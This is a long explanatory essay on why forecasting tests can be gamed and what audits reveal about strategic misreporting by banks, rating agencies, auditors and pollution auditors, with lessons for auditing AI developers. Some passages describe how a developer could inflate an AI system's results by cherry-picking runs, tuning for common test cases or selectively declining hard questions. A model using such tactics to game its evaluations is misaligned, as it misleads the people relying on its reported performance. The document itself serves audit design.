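Sandroni's *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (2003) proved that designing a harder test than calibration does not help if the test reaches its verdict after a fixed number of periods and rarely rejects correct forecasts. Olszewski and Sandroni's *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (2008) extended the result to examiners who can collect data for as long as they like. If a test passes correct forecasts at least 95% of the time, a forecaster who knows nothing can pass it with a probability as close to 95% as desired, whatever the outcomes are.

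The theorem assumes that the test is unlikely to reject correct forecasts, whatever process generates the outcomes, because the examiner rules out no process in advance. The test can use only the forecasts and outcomes so far, not what the forecaster would have said if events had gone differently. The forecaster must know the test or, if the examiner picks one at random, the probability of each. The forecaster must also be able to randomize and have unlimited computing power.

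The proof uses the same kind of game, except that the forecaster now wins by passing the test. If the rainmaker revealed the odds, the forecaster could state them and would usually pass, because the test rarely rejects correct forecasts. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to each of the rainmaker's strategies, and a minimax theorem again implies that one randomized strategy works against all of them, even if the forecaster doesn't know the odds.

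Some tests are so weak that passing them takes no mathematics. One such test only compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. Olszewski and Sandroni's strategy for passing it is to say 50% on the first day, then 100% whenever the forecasts so far add up to less than the number of wet days, and 0% whenever they add up to more. The two totals then never differ by more than half a day, so after 100 days the averages differ by at most half a percentage point. But the individual forecasts are terrible. If rain were as random as a coin toss, their Brier score would be about 0.5, twice as bad as saying 50% every day.

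Raising the penalty for failing does not keep ignorant forecasters away. Suppose failing costs $1 million and an expert with correct forecasts fails 5% of the time. The examiner has to pay the expert at least $50,000 to take part. But an ignorant forecaster with the right strategy also fails only about 5% of the time, so about the same fee attracts both. Olszewski and Sandroni prove this even for ignorant forecasters who judge every contract by its worst case. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) describes an exception, in which the chance to acquire more information makes a contract attractive to experts but not to ignorant forecasters.

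Foster and Vohra explain in their 2011 survey that proper scores are good for comparing forecasters but not for validating one alone, so these scores don't solve the problem. A Brier score of 0.21 is the best possible if every event really has a 70% chance, but poor if someone with better information could have predicted most of the events. To judge the score, the examiner would have to know how predictable the events were, which is part of what the forecaster is supposed to reveal.

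### Ways around the theorems

Adding a second forecaster changes the result. *Comparative testing of experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) describes a test that identifies which of two experts knows the true probabilities, to any desired precision and within a fixed time. The test compares the probabilities that the two experts gave to the events that occurred. Suppose one expert says 90% or 10% every day and favors the correct outcome on 18 days out of 20, while the other always says 50%. The outcomes are then about 1,570 times (1.8¹⁸ × 0.2²) as probable under the first expert's forecasts as under the second's.

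The minimax argument fails here because the ignorant forecaster now has to beat someone who knows more. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a region will have rain on 90% of days or on 10%. Someone who hasn't seen the toss can correctly give 50% for the first day, and a test of that forecaster alone can't fault that forecast. But Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that a rival who knows how the coin landed can do better. After some weeks of rain, the ignorant forecaster will have learned the climate and their forecasts will agree. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) states that either the test identifies the informed expert or the other expert's forecasts are close to the informed ones.

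In 2008, Feinberg and Stewart proposed a related test, which Foster and Vohra's survey calls cross-calibration. The examiner checks whether each expert is calibrated on the days when the other experts made a particular forecast. If one expert forecasts a 50% chance of rain every day, but it rains on nearly all the days when a rival forecasts 90%, the first expert fails. Both approaches need at least one expert who knows the truth. The survey also describes Olszewski and Sandroni's later result that if no expert knows the truth, they can all pass such a comparison with false forecasts, even without coordinating.

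Examiners can also rule out some processes in advance, but only certain restrictions help. Olszewski and Sandroni found that limiting the probability of rain to, for example, between 20% and 60% doesn't help, but that their result no longer holds if the probability always stays well away from 50%. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) shows that when the order of outcomes doesn't matter, ignorant forecasters can still pass if the data are finite. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) shows that, under general conditions, an examiner with prior beliefs about the process can very probably tell informed experts from uninformed ones. However, the test rejects real experts who forecast processes the examiner would quickly have learned anyway.

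An auditor can also demand a complete theory before any data arrive, including what the forecaster would predict after every possible history. Olszewski and Sandroni constructed such a test in *A nonmanipulable test* (2009). This demand may be realistic for AI, since a developer can give the auditor a frozen copy of a model to run on histories that never happened. But Foster and Vohra warn that such tests may take an extremely long time to expose an ignorant forecaster.

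Finally, the strategy that would let an ignorant forecaster pass may be too hard to compute. Fortnow and Vohra showed this in 2009 with a test in which the outcomes encode a large number followed by its factors. The test fails forecasters who don't give a high probability to the correct factors when they appear. Checking the factors is quick, but an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which nobody knows how to do quickly. Foster and Vohra conclude that people should be sceptical when a forecaster passes a test that is vastly simpler than the forecaster, and most current AI systems are vastly more complicated than most of the tests they take.

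### Which assumptions hold in a real audit

Real auditors usually know something about the process. A bank examiner has decades of default rates and can reject a forecast that is wildly inconsistent with them, at some risk of rejecting a correct one. Auditors also usually have a rival forecast, even if it comes only from last year's model or a simple formula. The winning strategies also require the forecaster to see outcomes between forecasts. A lender that estimates one-year default rates for 10,000 borrowers on the same day can't adjust later estimates to offset earlier errors, although it can still copy last year's base rate.

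The assumption that the forecaster knows the test is more realistic, since regulators publish their rules and developers know the popular benchmarks. Keeping the test secret helps, because Olszewski and Sandroni show that no single strategy lets an ignorant forecaster pass every possible test of the kind they study. An auditor whose choice of test is truly unpredictable therefore keeps some ability to detect ignorance. The limit on computing power offers less protection than it seems to, because the simple strategies for passing simple tests need almost no computation.

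A bank could game the Basel backtest of trading-loss models by reporting an absurdly high risk figure on 49 days out of 50 and a figure of zero on the fiftieth. If it loses money on half of all days, it can expect 2.5 exceptions in 250 days, the same number as with an accurate model. But the bank has no reason to do this, because the high figures would greatly increase its capital requirement.

Foster and Vohra describe how fund managers can use derivatives to look good for long periods while hiding the risk of a large loss. If a fund sells insurance against a crash that has a 5% chance of happening each year, it has a 77% chance of going five years without a crash loss. An AI developer could do something similar by tuning a system to do well on common cases at the expense of rare ones that the test is unlikely to include.

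### Random audits and penalties

Many false claims are simpler than this. A vendor knows that its system failed a test but says that it passed, and anyone who looks at the logs can find out. Penalties work here because an audit catches liars more often than honest claimants. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a rational offender weighs the gain from an offence against the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. An authority can therefore deter offenders by inspecting only a few cases, if the punishment is heavy enough.

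Suppose the auditor checks a fraction *a* of claims at random, detects a fraction *d* of the false ones it checks, and imposes a penalty *F*. If a false claim brings a gain of *g*, lying doesn't pay as long as

*a* × *d* × *F* > *g*.

If the auditor checks 5% of claims and catches half of the false ones it checks, a liar faces a 2.5% chance of punishment, so the penalty must exceed 40 times the gain to deter lying. Checking 20% of claims and catching 90% of the false ones would lower that multiple to about 5.6.

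The calculation assumes that the claimant can pay. If a false claim is worth $1 million to a start-up with total assets of $10 million, a $40 million penalty deters it no more than a $10 million one, so the auditor would have to check 20% of claims instead of 5%. Heavy penalties also fall on honest claimants when the auditor makes mistakes. If the auditor checks 5% of claims and wrongly condemns 2% of the true ones it checks, a penalty of 40 times the gain costs an honest claimant an average of 4% of that gain per claim. That average may be tolerable, but the few who are penalized could go bankrupt.

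Repeated lying is riskier. A developer that makes 100 false claims, each with an independent 2.5% chance of detection, has a 92% chance of being caught at least once. A modest penalty per claim may therefore be enough if the first detection leads the auditor to re-examine all the others. The auditor also has to draw the sample after the claims are final, since a developer who knows which 5% will be checked can be honest about only those.

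Auditors can check some kinds of claims more often than others. In 1979 Robert Townsend analysed a lender who can observe a borrower's profits only by paying for an inspection. The lender should inspect only borrowers who say they can't repay in full, because nobody gains by pretending to owe more than necessary. Townsend also noted that inspecting such borrowers at random may be cheaper than inspecting all of them. Similarly, if an AI agent's vendor earns a fee for each completed job, the auditor should check the agent's reports of success and mostly skip its reports of failure. If the penalty for a false report is fixed, the auditor should check jobs at a rate proportional to their fees.

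### Choosing what to claim

Claimants usually choose which claims to make, and scores and penalties apply only to those claims. Where it rains on 5% of days, a forecaster with no skill can say 5% every day and get a Brier score of 0.0475 (lower is better). A skilled forecaster in a place where it rains half the time might score 0.15. Gneiting and Raftery caution that scores are directly comparable only if they cover exactly the same situations. A skill score would correct the ranking by giving the unskilled forecaster 0% and the skilled one 40%, but forecasters can sometimes improve a skill score by misreporting. For skill scores based on the Brier score, at least, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible over many independent forecasts.

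An AI system that can decline to answer creates the same problem. Suppose it gets 95% of 60 easy questions right and 60% of 40 hard ones. Its accuracy is 81% if it answers everything and 95% if it declines the hard questions. Declining may be what users want, but the developer then has to publish both the system's accuracy and how often it declines.

Vague wording is harder to correct afterwards. If a system makes 100 predictions such as "demand may weaken significantly", perhaps 40 will clearly come true, 30 will clearly fail and 30 will be arguable. The developer can then report a success rate of 70% and a critic 40%, without either of them lying. The psychologist Philip Tetlock could show how badly political and economic pundits forecast because he had numbers and dates. In his figures, as quoted by Foster and Vohra, optimists gave rosy ten-year scenarios a 65% chance on average, and 15%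 came true. Pessimists gave bleak ones 70%, and 12% came true. If every forecast had matched its group's average, the Brier scores would be about 0.38 and 0.44, much worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

Claimants can also make many claims and publish only the successful ones. If 1,024 people each predict a different sequence of ten coin tosses, one of them will get all ten right. A developer can use the same method by running a model that many times with slightly different settings and showing customers only the best run. Even a developer that tests just 20 useless versions of a system, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, has a 64% chance that at least one passes.

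*Pre-registration* means depositing claims with a third party before the outcomes are known. A useful entry includes the exact claim, its probability, the date by which it will be settled, and the source that will be used to settle it, which removes most of the vagueness. To prevent selective publication, the registry has to number and publish every entry. Even then, a developer can register under several names, or run private trials first and register only the version that did best. The private trials do little harm if the registered version is scored on new outcomes.

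Pre-registration leaves the developer free to choose easy questions, so the auditor should choose the questions, preferably by drawing at random from the cases the system will handle in use. If several systems answer the same questions, their scores are comparable. The auditor also needs a rule for missing answers, such as scoring each one as if the system had stated the base rate. The Basel rule is stricter and counts a day without a figure as an exception. Auditors can also choose badly, for instance by picking questions unlike the system's real work or so difficult that every system fails. If a developer might already have the answers, the auditor has to keep the questions secret until the system is frozen. Questions about the future need less secrecy because nobody can look up the answers yet.

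## Risk models, credit ratings and company audits compared with what followed

Banks, rating agencies and company auditors record claims about the future, and the outcomes are usually known within a few years, so researchers can check whether these firms skew their claims when they benefit from doing so, as economic theory predicts. Bank records are the most informative because a bank's benefit from understating its risk varies by quarter and by loan.

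### Banks that broke their own loss limits

For *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng collected 497 quarterly observations from 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. They recorded the banks' value-at-risk figures and the number of exceptions, the days on which a bank lost more than its figure.

A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a model that covers 99% of days should produce 0.63 exceptions per quarter. The banks averaged 0.54 over 2002–2013, but the average was 0.09 in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013. Their risk estimates were too cautious in calm years and far too low during the financial crisis. An examiner who pooled all twelve years would have called the models well calibrated, because 0.54 is close to 0.63.

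The crisis alone could explain the jump, since markets moved more than any model had predicted. Begley and colleagues asked whether banks short of equity did worse than the rest. Equity is the owners' money in a bank, which absorbs its losses. Regulators require more equity from banks that report higher trading risk, and raising it is most expensive for banks that already have little, so those banks gain the most from reporting a low figure.

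Exceptions measure understatement well because the number expected doesn't depend on how much risk a bank takes. A bank that doubles its bets should report about twice the risk, and its losses should still exceed the reported figure on one day in a hundred. If they exceed it more often, the figure was too low for the risk the bank was taking.

Begley and colleagues measured each bank's equity at the start of a quarter and counted the exceptions that followed. They compared each bank with its own average, so that a bank with permanently poor modellers would not distort the result, and they removed effects common to all banks in a quarter. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, an increase equal to about twice the sample's average number of exceptions.

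Under some simplifying assumptions, they estimate that such a bank understated its risk by about 20%, which would cut the capital it had to hold against trading losses by a fifth. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Adding 1.17 exceptions to the expected 0.63 makes 1.8 in 63 days, or 2.9% of days. If trading results follow a normal distribution, losses exceed 1.90 standard deviations on 2.9% of days and 2.33 on 1% of days, so the bank's figure was about 18% too low.

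However, this average combines periods in which the effect differed greatly. In the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same shortfall in equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions. When Begley and colleagues left out the crisis, from mid-2007 to the end of 2009, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero in their full comparison, so their evidence is mostly about how 16 banks behaved in one crisis.

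### Using the jump in penalties

Banks may have exceeded their limits without intending to mislead. The banks least prepared for the crisis probably had the worst models and lost the most money, so their equity fell as their exceptions rose. Begley and colleagues tried to separate this explanation from deliberate misreporting using the boundary between the green and yellow zones of the Basel backtest, where a fifth exception within a year brings extra scrutiny and a higher capital requirement.

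At the start of each quarter, the researchers counted a bank's exceptions over the previous three quarters. A bank with three or fewer could expect to finish the year in the green zone even if it had one more, so it had good reason to report cautiously. A bank with four to eight could expect to be in the yellow zone and face the supervisor's questions whatever it did, so it had less to lose by understating its risk. There is no obvious reason why the models would suddenly be worse at banks with four exceptions than at banks with three.

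Banks above the boundary averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks below it. Among banks with two to seven past exceptions, the averages were 2.48 above the boundary and 0.50 below it. Low equity was also associated with a larger rise in exceptions among banks above the boundary than among those below it. The researchers found no meaningful effect when they repeated the test with artificial boundaries at other points.

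This test is weak because only 24 of its 445 observations were in the group just above the boundary, while 392 were below it. Faulty models also tend to stay faulty, so banks with more past exceptions would have more future ones even if nobody were gaming the test. This could explain a good part of the raw difference. The change in incentive is also less clear-cut than argued. Under the rules of the time, the fifth exception raised the capital multiplier from 3 to 3.4 and the sixth raised it to 3.5, so another exception still increased a yellow-zone bank's multiplier, but by less.

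Other results suggest that banks under-reported risk strategically. The link between low equity and exceptions was stronger at banks with large trading books, which could save more capital by under-reporting, and after a fall in the bank's share price, when raising equity is harder. The link held when Begley and colleagues excluded 2007, when the shock surprised everyone, and when they controlled for a bank's recent exceptions. They also found that reported risk, which normally rises after volatile markets, rose less at banks with low equity, possibly because those banks chose volatility assumptions that kept it down. This last result was only weakly significant in their main test.

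If the strategic reading is right, the Basel penalty was poorly timed. A bank saves capital today and faces the penalty up to a year later, if at all, when new equity may be much cheaper. A penalty that deters lying in ordinary times can fail in a crisis because the gain from lying grows and the penalty doesn't. Begley and colleagues suggest tying the penalty to how short of capital the bank and the banking sector are. This would restore the incentive to report honestly, but it would also penalize weak banks most when a failure does the most damage. Their other suggestion, which has fewer drawbacks, is for supervisors to compare each bank's exceptions with the average for all banks in the same quarter. A market shock raises every bank's count, so a count far above the average needs more explanation.

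### Two estimates for the same borrower

Loans offer a sharper test, because two banks that lend to the same company are both estimating the probability that it will default. In 2007 Germany adopted the Basel II rules, which let a bank base the capital it held against each loan on its own estimate of the borrower's probability of default within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank had to hold. Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in the data chose to do this, because it required expensive risk systems, but those 45 held about half of the loans.

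These banks could not switch all at once because the supervisor had to approve the model behind each portfolio, such as loans to small firms or to one industry, and this took years. Meanwhile, a bank's estimates determined its capital requirement for some of its loans but not for others. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) used this overlap to examine loans from 2008 to 2012, with data from the German central bank's register, to which banks must report all large loans.

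| Loans of the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Estimates set the capital requirement | Estimates did not set it |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, range over the years | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average interest rate charged | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The default estimates that affected capital requirements were lower than actual default rates in every year. The other estimates closely matched actual rates in 2008 and were slightly too high afterwards. In an earlier working paper for the European Central Bank, Behn and colleagues put the shortfall at 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

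To account for differences between borrowers, Behn and colleagues looked at companies that had a loan of each type from different banks in the same year. The bank whose capital depended on the estimate reported a probability of default 22% to 29% lower than the other bank. German loan agreements usually treat a default on one loan as a default on all of them, so contract terms could not explain the gap, and at most one of the two estimates could be right.

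Under the capital formula, small changes in the estimated default probability affect required capital most for the safest borrowers. Behn and colleagues sorted the loans into four groups by reported risk. In the safest group, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the borrowers defaulted. In the riskiest group, defaults were only 1.2 times as frequent as reported.

Part of that pattern would appear even if every bank were honest. Sorting loans by a noisy estimate fills the lowest group with loans whose estimates happened to be too low. The highest group should then contain estimates that were too high, but its estimates were also too low on average. Noise can exaggerate the differences between the groups, but it can't explain why the estimates were too low in all four.

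For each €100 of unsecured lending in the safest group, the banks needed €1.90 of capital under their own estimates and would have needed €6.10 under the actual default rates. Across all four groups, Behn and colleagues calculated a gap of €34.7 billion, or 76% of the capital then required for the unsecured part of these loans. The banks that used their own models also increased their lending by about 9% relative to banks that did not, so small banks lost business to large banks whose models understated their risks.

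### Selection, the crisis and the winner's curse

An unexpected rise in defaults during the crisis doesn't explain the German data well. The same banks' other estimates held up through the same recession, and the difference between the two groups of estimates persisted during the recovery.

Selection bias is a more serious worry, since nobody assigned portfolios to the new rules at random. But supervisors approved the best models first, and the approved models were better at telling borrowers who would default from those who would not, which should have made their estimates more accurate.

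A bank could still have pushed for early approval of models that were already too optimistic. To test this, Behn and colleagues compared loans granted in the year before the reform with loans granted in the year after, when both groups were under approved models. In 2009 the estimates for the newer loans fell short of actual defaults by 0.8 percentage points more than those for the older loans, and in 2010 by about one point more. Loans outside the new rules showed no such difference. If the models had been too optimistic from the start, the estimates for the older loans should have fallen just as far short.

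The banks understated the risk of new loans, for which there was no earlier estimate to compare. They did not simply lower their estimates for existing borrowers once a portfolio had moved to the new rules, a change that a supervisor would have noticed. Some of the model's inputs depend on judgement, and Behn and colleagues suggest that loan officers may have left unfavourable impressions of a borrower out of them.

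Reported risks could also be too low without any dishonesty, because of the *winner's curse*. Suppose five banks estimate a company's risk honestly but with some error. The bank with the most optimistic estimate needs the least capital, offers the best terms and gets the loan. Only its estimate appears in the register, and on average it will be too low. Behn and colleagues can't rule this out. Their main argument against it is that banks charged higher interest where they had reported lower risk, even to the same company in the same year. A bank that believed its estimate would have had little reason to do so.

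The interest rates deserve some caution because the register doesn't record them. The researchers inferred them from repayment schedules and company accounts for 11,759 yearly observations, a small part of the data. Banks could also adjust prices freely but needed the supervisor's permission to change an approved model, so prices may have reflected bad news sooner even if no bank was hiding it. The banks held too little capital whatever their motive, but the motive matters for the remedy. A penalty can deter a bank that knows its figure is wrong, while a bank misled by the winner's curse needs to correct its model.

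Evidence from elsewhere also suggests that incentives affect banks' risk estimates. In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) found that when several banks lent to one borrower through a syndicate, those with less capital reported lower risk estimates. The German data show the same pattern among banks that lend to the same firm.

The supervisors had access to the estimates and the defaults, yet they missed the problem or tolerated it. Many of these banks ran more than a hundred models. Supervisors assessed the models one at a time, and each had too few defaults to prove a bias. They also did not see interest rates. Behn and colleagues could see the shortfall because they pooled tens of thousands of loans from all 45 banks.

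### Understating risk with permitted methods

A bank can report a low figure for trading risk without falsifying anything, because the rules allow several ways of calculating it. For *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova read the financial reports of 17 large banks from 2002 to 2019 to find out which methods the banks used.

Banks can estimate their possible losses by replaying past market movements or by using *Monte Carlo simulation*, which generates many random scenarios, including some that have never occurred. They must use at least one year of market data. They must also estimate losses over ten days, either by modeling them directly or by multiplying the one-day estimate by the square root of ten.

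By the most conservative estimates in a draft of the paper, Monte Carlo simulation raised the reported risk by 10%, scaling up the one-day figure raised it by 13%, and using more than the minimum amount of data raised it by 50%. Outside periods of high volatility, banks with the lower figures did not have frequent exceptions, so the Basel backtest rarely penalized them.

Mariathasan and colleagues report that banks with low equity were on average 30% less likely to choose conservative methods. These banks were less likely to use Monte Carlo simulation or more than the minimum one year of past data. They were also less likely to model ten-day losses directly, but this does not fit the pattern well because, by the draft's estimates, the alternative of scaling up losses from a shorter period gives a higher figure. In the version accepted for publication, Merrouche and colleagues (2026) add that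 banks with a less conservative simulation method had higher actual trading risk but reported less.

The practice is hard to punish because a bank may have a legitimate reason for its choice: replaying past movements is simpler and easier to explain than Monte Carlo simulation. No single report contains a false statement, so a supervisor can detect the bias only by examining which banks choose which methods, and when.

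### Why a public record did not discipline credit raters

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, on a scale from AAA down to default. Until about 1970, investors paid for the ratings. The agencies then began to charge the companies whose bonds they rate, which gives an agency a reason to please the company it is judging.

The agencies didn't all make the change at once, which allowed a test much like the German one. Moody's started charging issuers of corporate bonds in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P switched, its ratings rose to match Moody's, and the rise was concentrated in bonds that were expected to bring in higher fees or had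 weaker credit quality.

Credit rating agencies publish studies of how many bonds in each rating category later defaulted, so anyone can check their ratings against outcomes. Corporate bonds with higher ratings generally do default less. Investors who trusted that record before 2007 also trusted AAA ratings on securities made from pools of home loans. The arranger divides the income from the loans into layers. Losses hit the bottom layer first and reach the top one only if very many borrowers fail to pay. The top layer's rating therefore depends heavily on how likely borrowers are to default at the same time.

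When house prices fell across the United States, many mortgages defaulted at the same time. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. But a downgrade is a revised claim, and the eventual losses were smaller than the downgrades suggested. Ospina and Uhlig (2018) followed American mortgage securities until 2013 and found average losses of 2.3% on those initially rated AAA.

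The worst failures were among *collateralized debt obligations*, which repackaged layers of other securities, often the riskier layers of mortgage pools. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the statistician Nate Silver reports that S&P gave AAA-rated obligations of this kind a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years. About 28% of them defaulted, more than 200 times the predicted rate. Because the defaults had much the same cause, they are weaker evidence of S&P's average accuracy than hundreds of independent failures would be, but they show that S&P badly misjudged how closely the loans were linked.

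The published record of credit ratings came mostly from decades of data on companies. It was little help in judging the ratings of securities backed by risky mortgages. Those securities were newer and had existed mainly while house prices were rising, so an examiner would have had to treat their ratings as coming from a new system with hardly any outcomes to check.

Even if a relevant record had existed, the agencies would have been slow to suffer for their mistakes, because they earned their fees when a security went on sale and defaults came years later. Arrangers could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous. Many investors needed the ratings to satisfy regulations, so they had to keep using them even if they doubted their accuracy. The agencies also described ratings as opinions on relative risk and did not promise a particular default rate, which made a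 rating hard to prove wrong.

*Rating the Raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) models when the fear of losing its reputation keeps a rating agency honest. In the model, this fear is sufficient only if enough of the agency's income comes from sources other than rating complex products. Otherwise, an agency with a good reputation gains more from lenient ratings than it loses by risking that reputation. By the Commission's figures, rating complex products brought in 44% of Moody's revenue in 2006, up from 33% in 2000.

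Griffin and Tang (2012) found some direct evidence of leniency too. In a sample of 916 collateralized debt obligations, a leading agency often made the AAA layer larger than its own main model supported. The obligations with the largest adjustments later had the worst downgrades. An auditor who compared the ratings with the agency's model could have seen the adjustments before any loan defaulted.

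### Auditors' warnings and later bankruptcies

Auditors examining a company's accounts must also consider whether it can stay in business, usually for the next year. If they have substantial doubt, they say so in their report. This *going-concern warning* is one of the few forward-looking claims in an audit, and researchers have compared it with later bankruptcies for decades.

*Audit Reporting for Going-Concern Uncertainty* (Carson and colleagues, 2013) reviews research on auditors' warnings that a company may fail, and finds high rates of both false alarms and missed bankruptcies. In American studies, roughly 80% to 90% of the companies that received a warning did not fail in the following year, and some 40% to 50% of the companies that went bankrupt had received no warning in their last audit report.

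The two rates have different denominators, so they can't be added or averaged. Suppose 100 companies go bankrupt in a year and auditors had warned 55 of them. If 85% of warned companies survive, the auditors must have issued about 367 warnings, 312 of them to companies that survived.

Whether those 312 were mistakes depends on what "substantial doubt" means. A 15% chance of failure within a year is many times that of an ordinary listed company, and most investors would want to know about it. If auditors wrote "15%" instead, their warnings would look well calibrated. Because they state no probability, critics can count every survivor as a false alarm, and auditors can reply that they never predicted bankruptcy. The auditors have the support of American auditing standards, under which a company's failure after a clean report does not in itself show that the audit was inadequate.

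The missed bankruptcies are harder to excuse, although some companies fail from events nobody could have foreseen when the auditor signed. Auditors also have mixed incentives, because the company that pays them may replace them after a warning, while investors may sue them for staying silent before a collapse. The energy company Enron's failure in late 2001, which brought down its auditor, made the danger of staying silent much more vivid. Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama (2005) studied companies that went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003 and found that auditors were more likely to have warned about them after December 2001 than before.

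An auditor's warning that a company may fail can also affect whether it does. Banks may refuse to renew the company's loans, and suppliers may demand cash in advance, so a company that would have survived fails and the auditor appears to have been right. Or the warning may frighten the owners into putting in more money. If that saves the company, the warning counts as a false alarm even though it helped. A simple comparison of warnings with bankruptcies can't separate these effects from good or bad judgement. Gerakos and colleagues (2016) tried to do so with a statistical model and concluded that warnings cause some bankruptcies, but that the effect is small.

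Bankruptcies test only this part of an auditor's work. For the rest, the United States relies on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after Enron and similar scandals. Its inspectors review a selection of finished audits to check whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinion. In 2024 they found too little evidence in 39% of the audits they reviewed, down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%.

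These rates measure how many inspected audits were deficient, so they don't show that 39% of company accounts were wrong. An auditor may fail to check a revenue figure that happens to be correct, and the PCAOB cautions that a deficiency does not necessarily imply a misstatement. Its inspectors also choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. The inspections are closer to a process audit than to an outcome check. An outcome check would count how often companies later had to correct accounts their auditor had approved, but it would miss undiscovered errors.

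### From banks to AI developers

AI developers are in much the same position as the banks. They usually measure their own systems' failure rates, and a low figure can help them sell a product or release it sooner. They also make choices that could defensibly go more than one way, such as how many attempts a system gets at each task, which questions to include and who grades the answers. An auditor could borrow from the work on trading risk by asking for results under every reasonable method, or at least recording whether a developer changes its method shortly before an important release.

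The German comparison suggests that an auditor could also look for two estimates of the same risk, only one of which has consequences for the developer. If the engineers who plan customer support expect an agent to fail on 6% of jobs, but the sales contract says 3%, the auditor has a reason to ask questions before any outcomes are known. Similarly, a developer that claims an error rate of one in a thousand but won't offer even a modest refund for errors may not believe its own claim, although it may just be avoiding legal risk.

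Other advantages of the bank studies will be hard to reproduce in audits of AI systems. A trading desk learns its profit or loss every day in an agreed unit, money. An AI assistant's errors range from a misspelt name to a wrong dose of medicine, so their total depends on how someone weights them. Users also never notice many of the errors. Banks in Germany had to report their estimates and their borrowers' defaults to a central register that they did not control, whereas AI developers mostly hold the records of their own systems' use.

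Even with that register, Behn and colleagues did not circulate their first working paper until 2014, seven years after the reform. The finding could still influence the rules because the banks had kept the same general approach, but AI developers rarely keep a model that long.

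## Experiments that test the auditors

Banks' incentives were not assigned at random, so the results of the bank studies could always have other explanations. An experiment can rule out most of them. Researchers either assign auditors' incentives at random or hide a known fault in a system, then compare the auditors' reports with the truth.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with a high potential to pollute must submit an environmental audit every year. The plant chooses and pays the audit firm. The auditors visit in each of three seasons, measure the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and send their report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The regulator can withdraw an auditor's certificate for false reports, and a firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. But plants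 paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, which means many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

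Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

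Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors did not know their readings might be checked. For dust in chimney gas, those auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, and 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of it. Of the colleges' readings, 59% were above the limit and only 19% were in that range just below it. Day-to-day variation in pollution could easily make an honest auditor and an honest college disagree about one plant, but it would not put so many of the auditors' readings just below the limit.

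The estimates for all pollutants together give these approximate figures:

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat readings by the colleges | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Auditors' reports | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

Duflo and colleagues treat the gap as the rate at which auditors falsely reported a reading as compliant. The new system cut it by about 80%. The gap is strictly a net figure, because a false report of a violation at one plant would cancel out a false report of compliance at another, but auditors had little reason to invent violations.

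About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured the plants' pollution directly. Pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Nearly all of the reduction was in waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

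The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, probably because the regulator punished them hardest. It threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases when a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% when it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The average cut also depends heavily on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They had reasons to think those readings were genuine, but the effect on reporting is much better established than the effect on pollution.

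### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment shows that the package worked but not how much each part contributed, because every plant under the new system got the lottery, the central pool and the repeat readings together. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of audit systems in many fields, cites the trial as evidence that auditors are more accurate when the audited firm doesn't pay them. That may be true, but the trial did not test payment alone. Duflo and colleagues doubt that the parts would work well separately. An auditor whom nobody checks could take a higher fee and keep inventing readings, and a plant that could still choose its auditor would look for a lenient one, no matter who paid.

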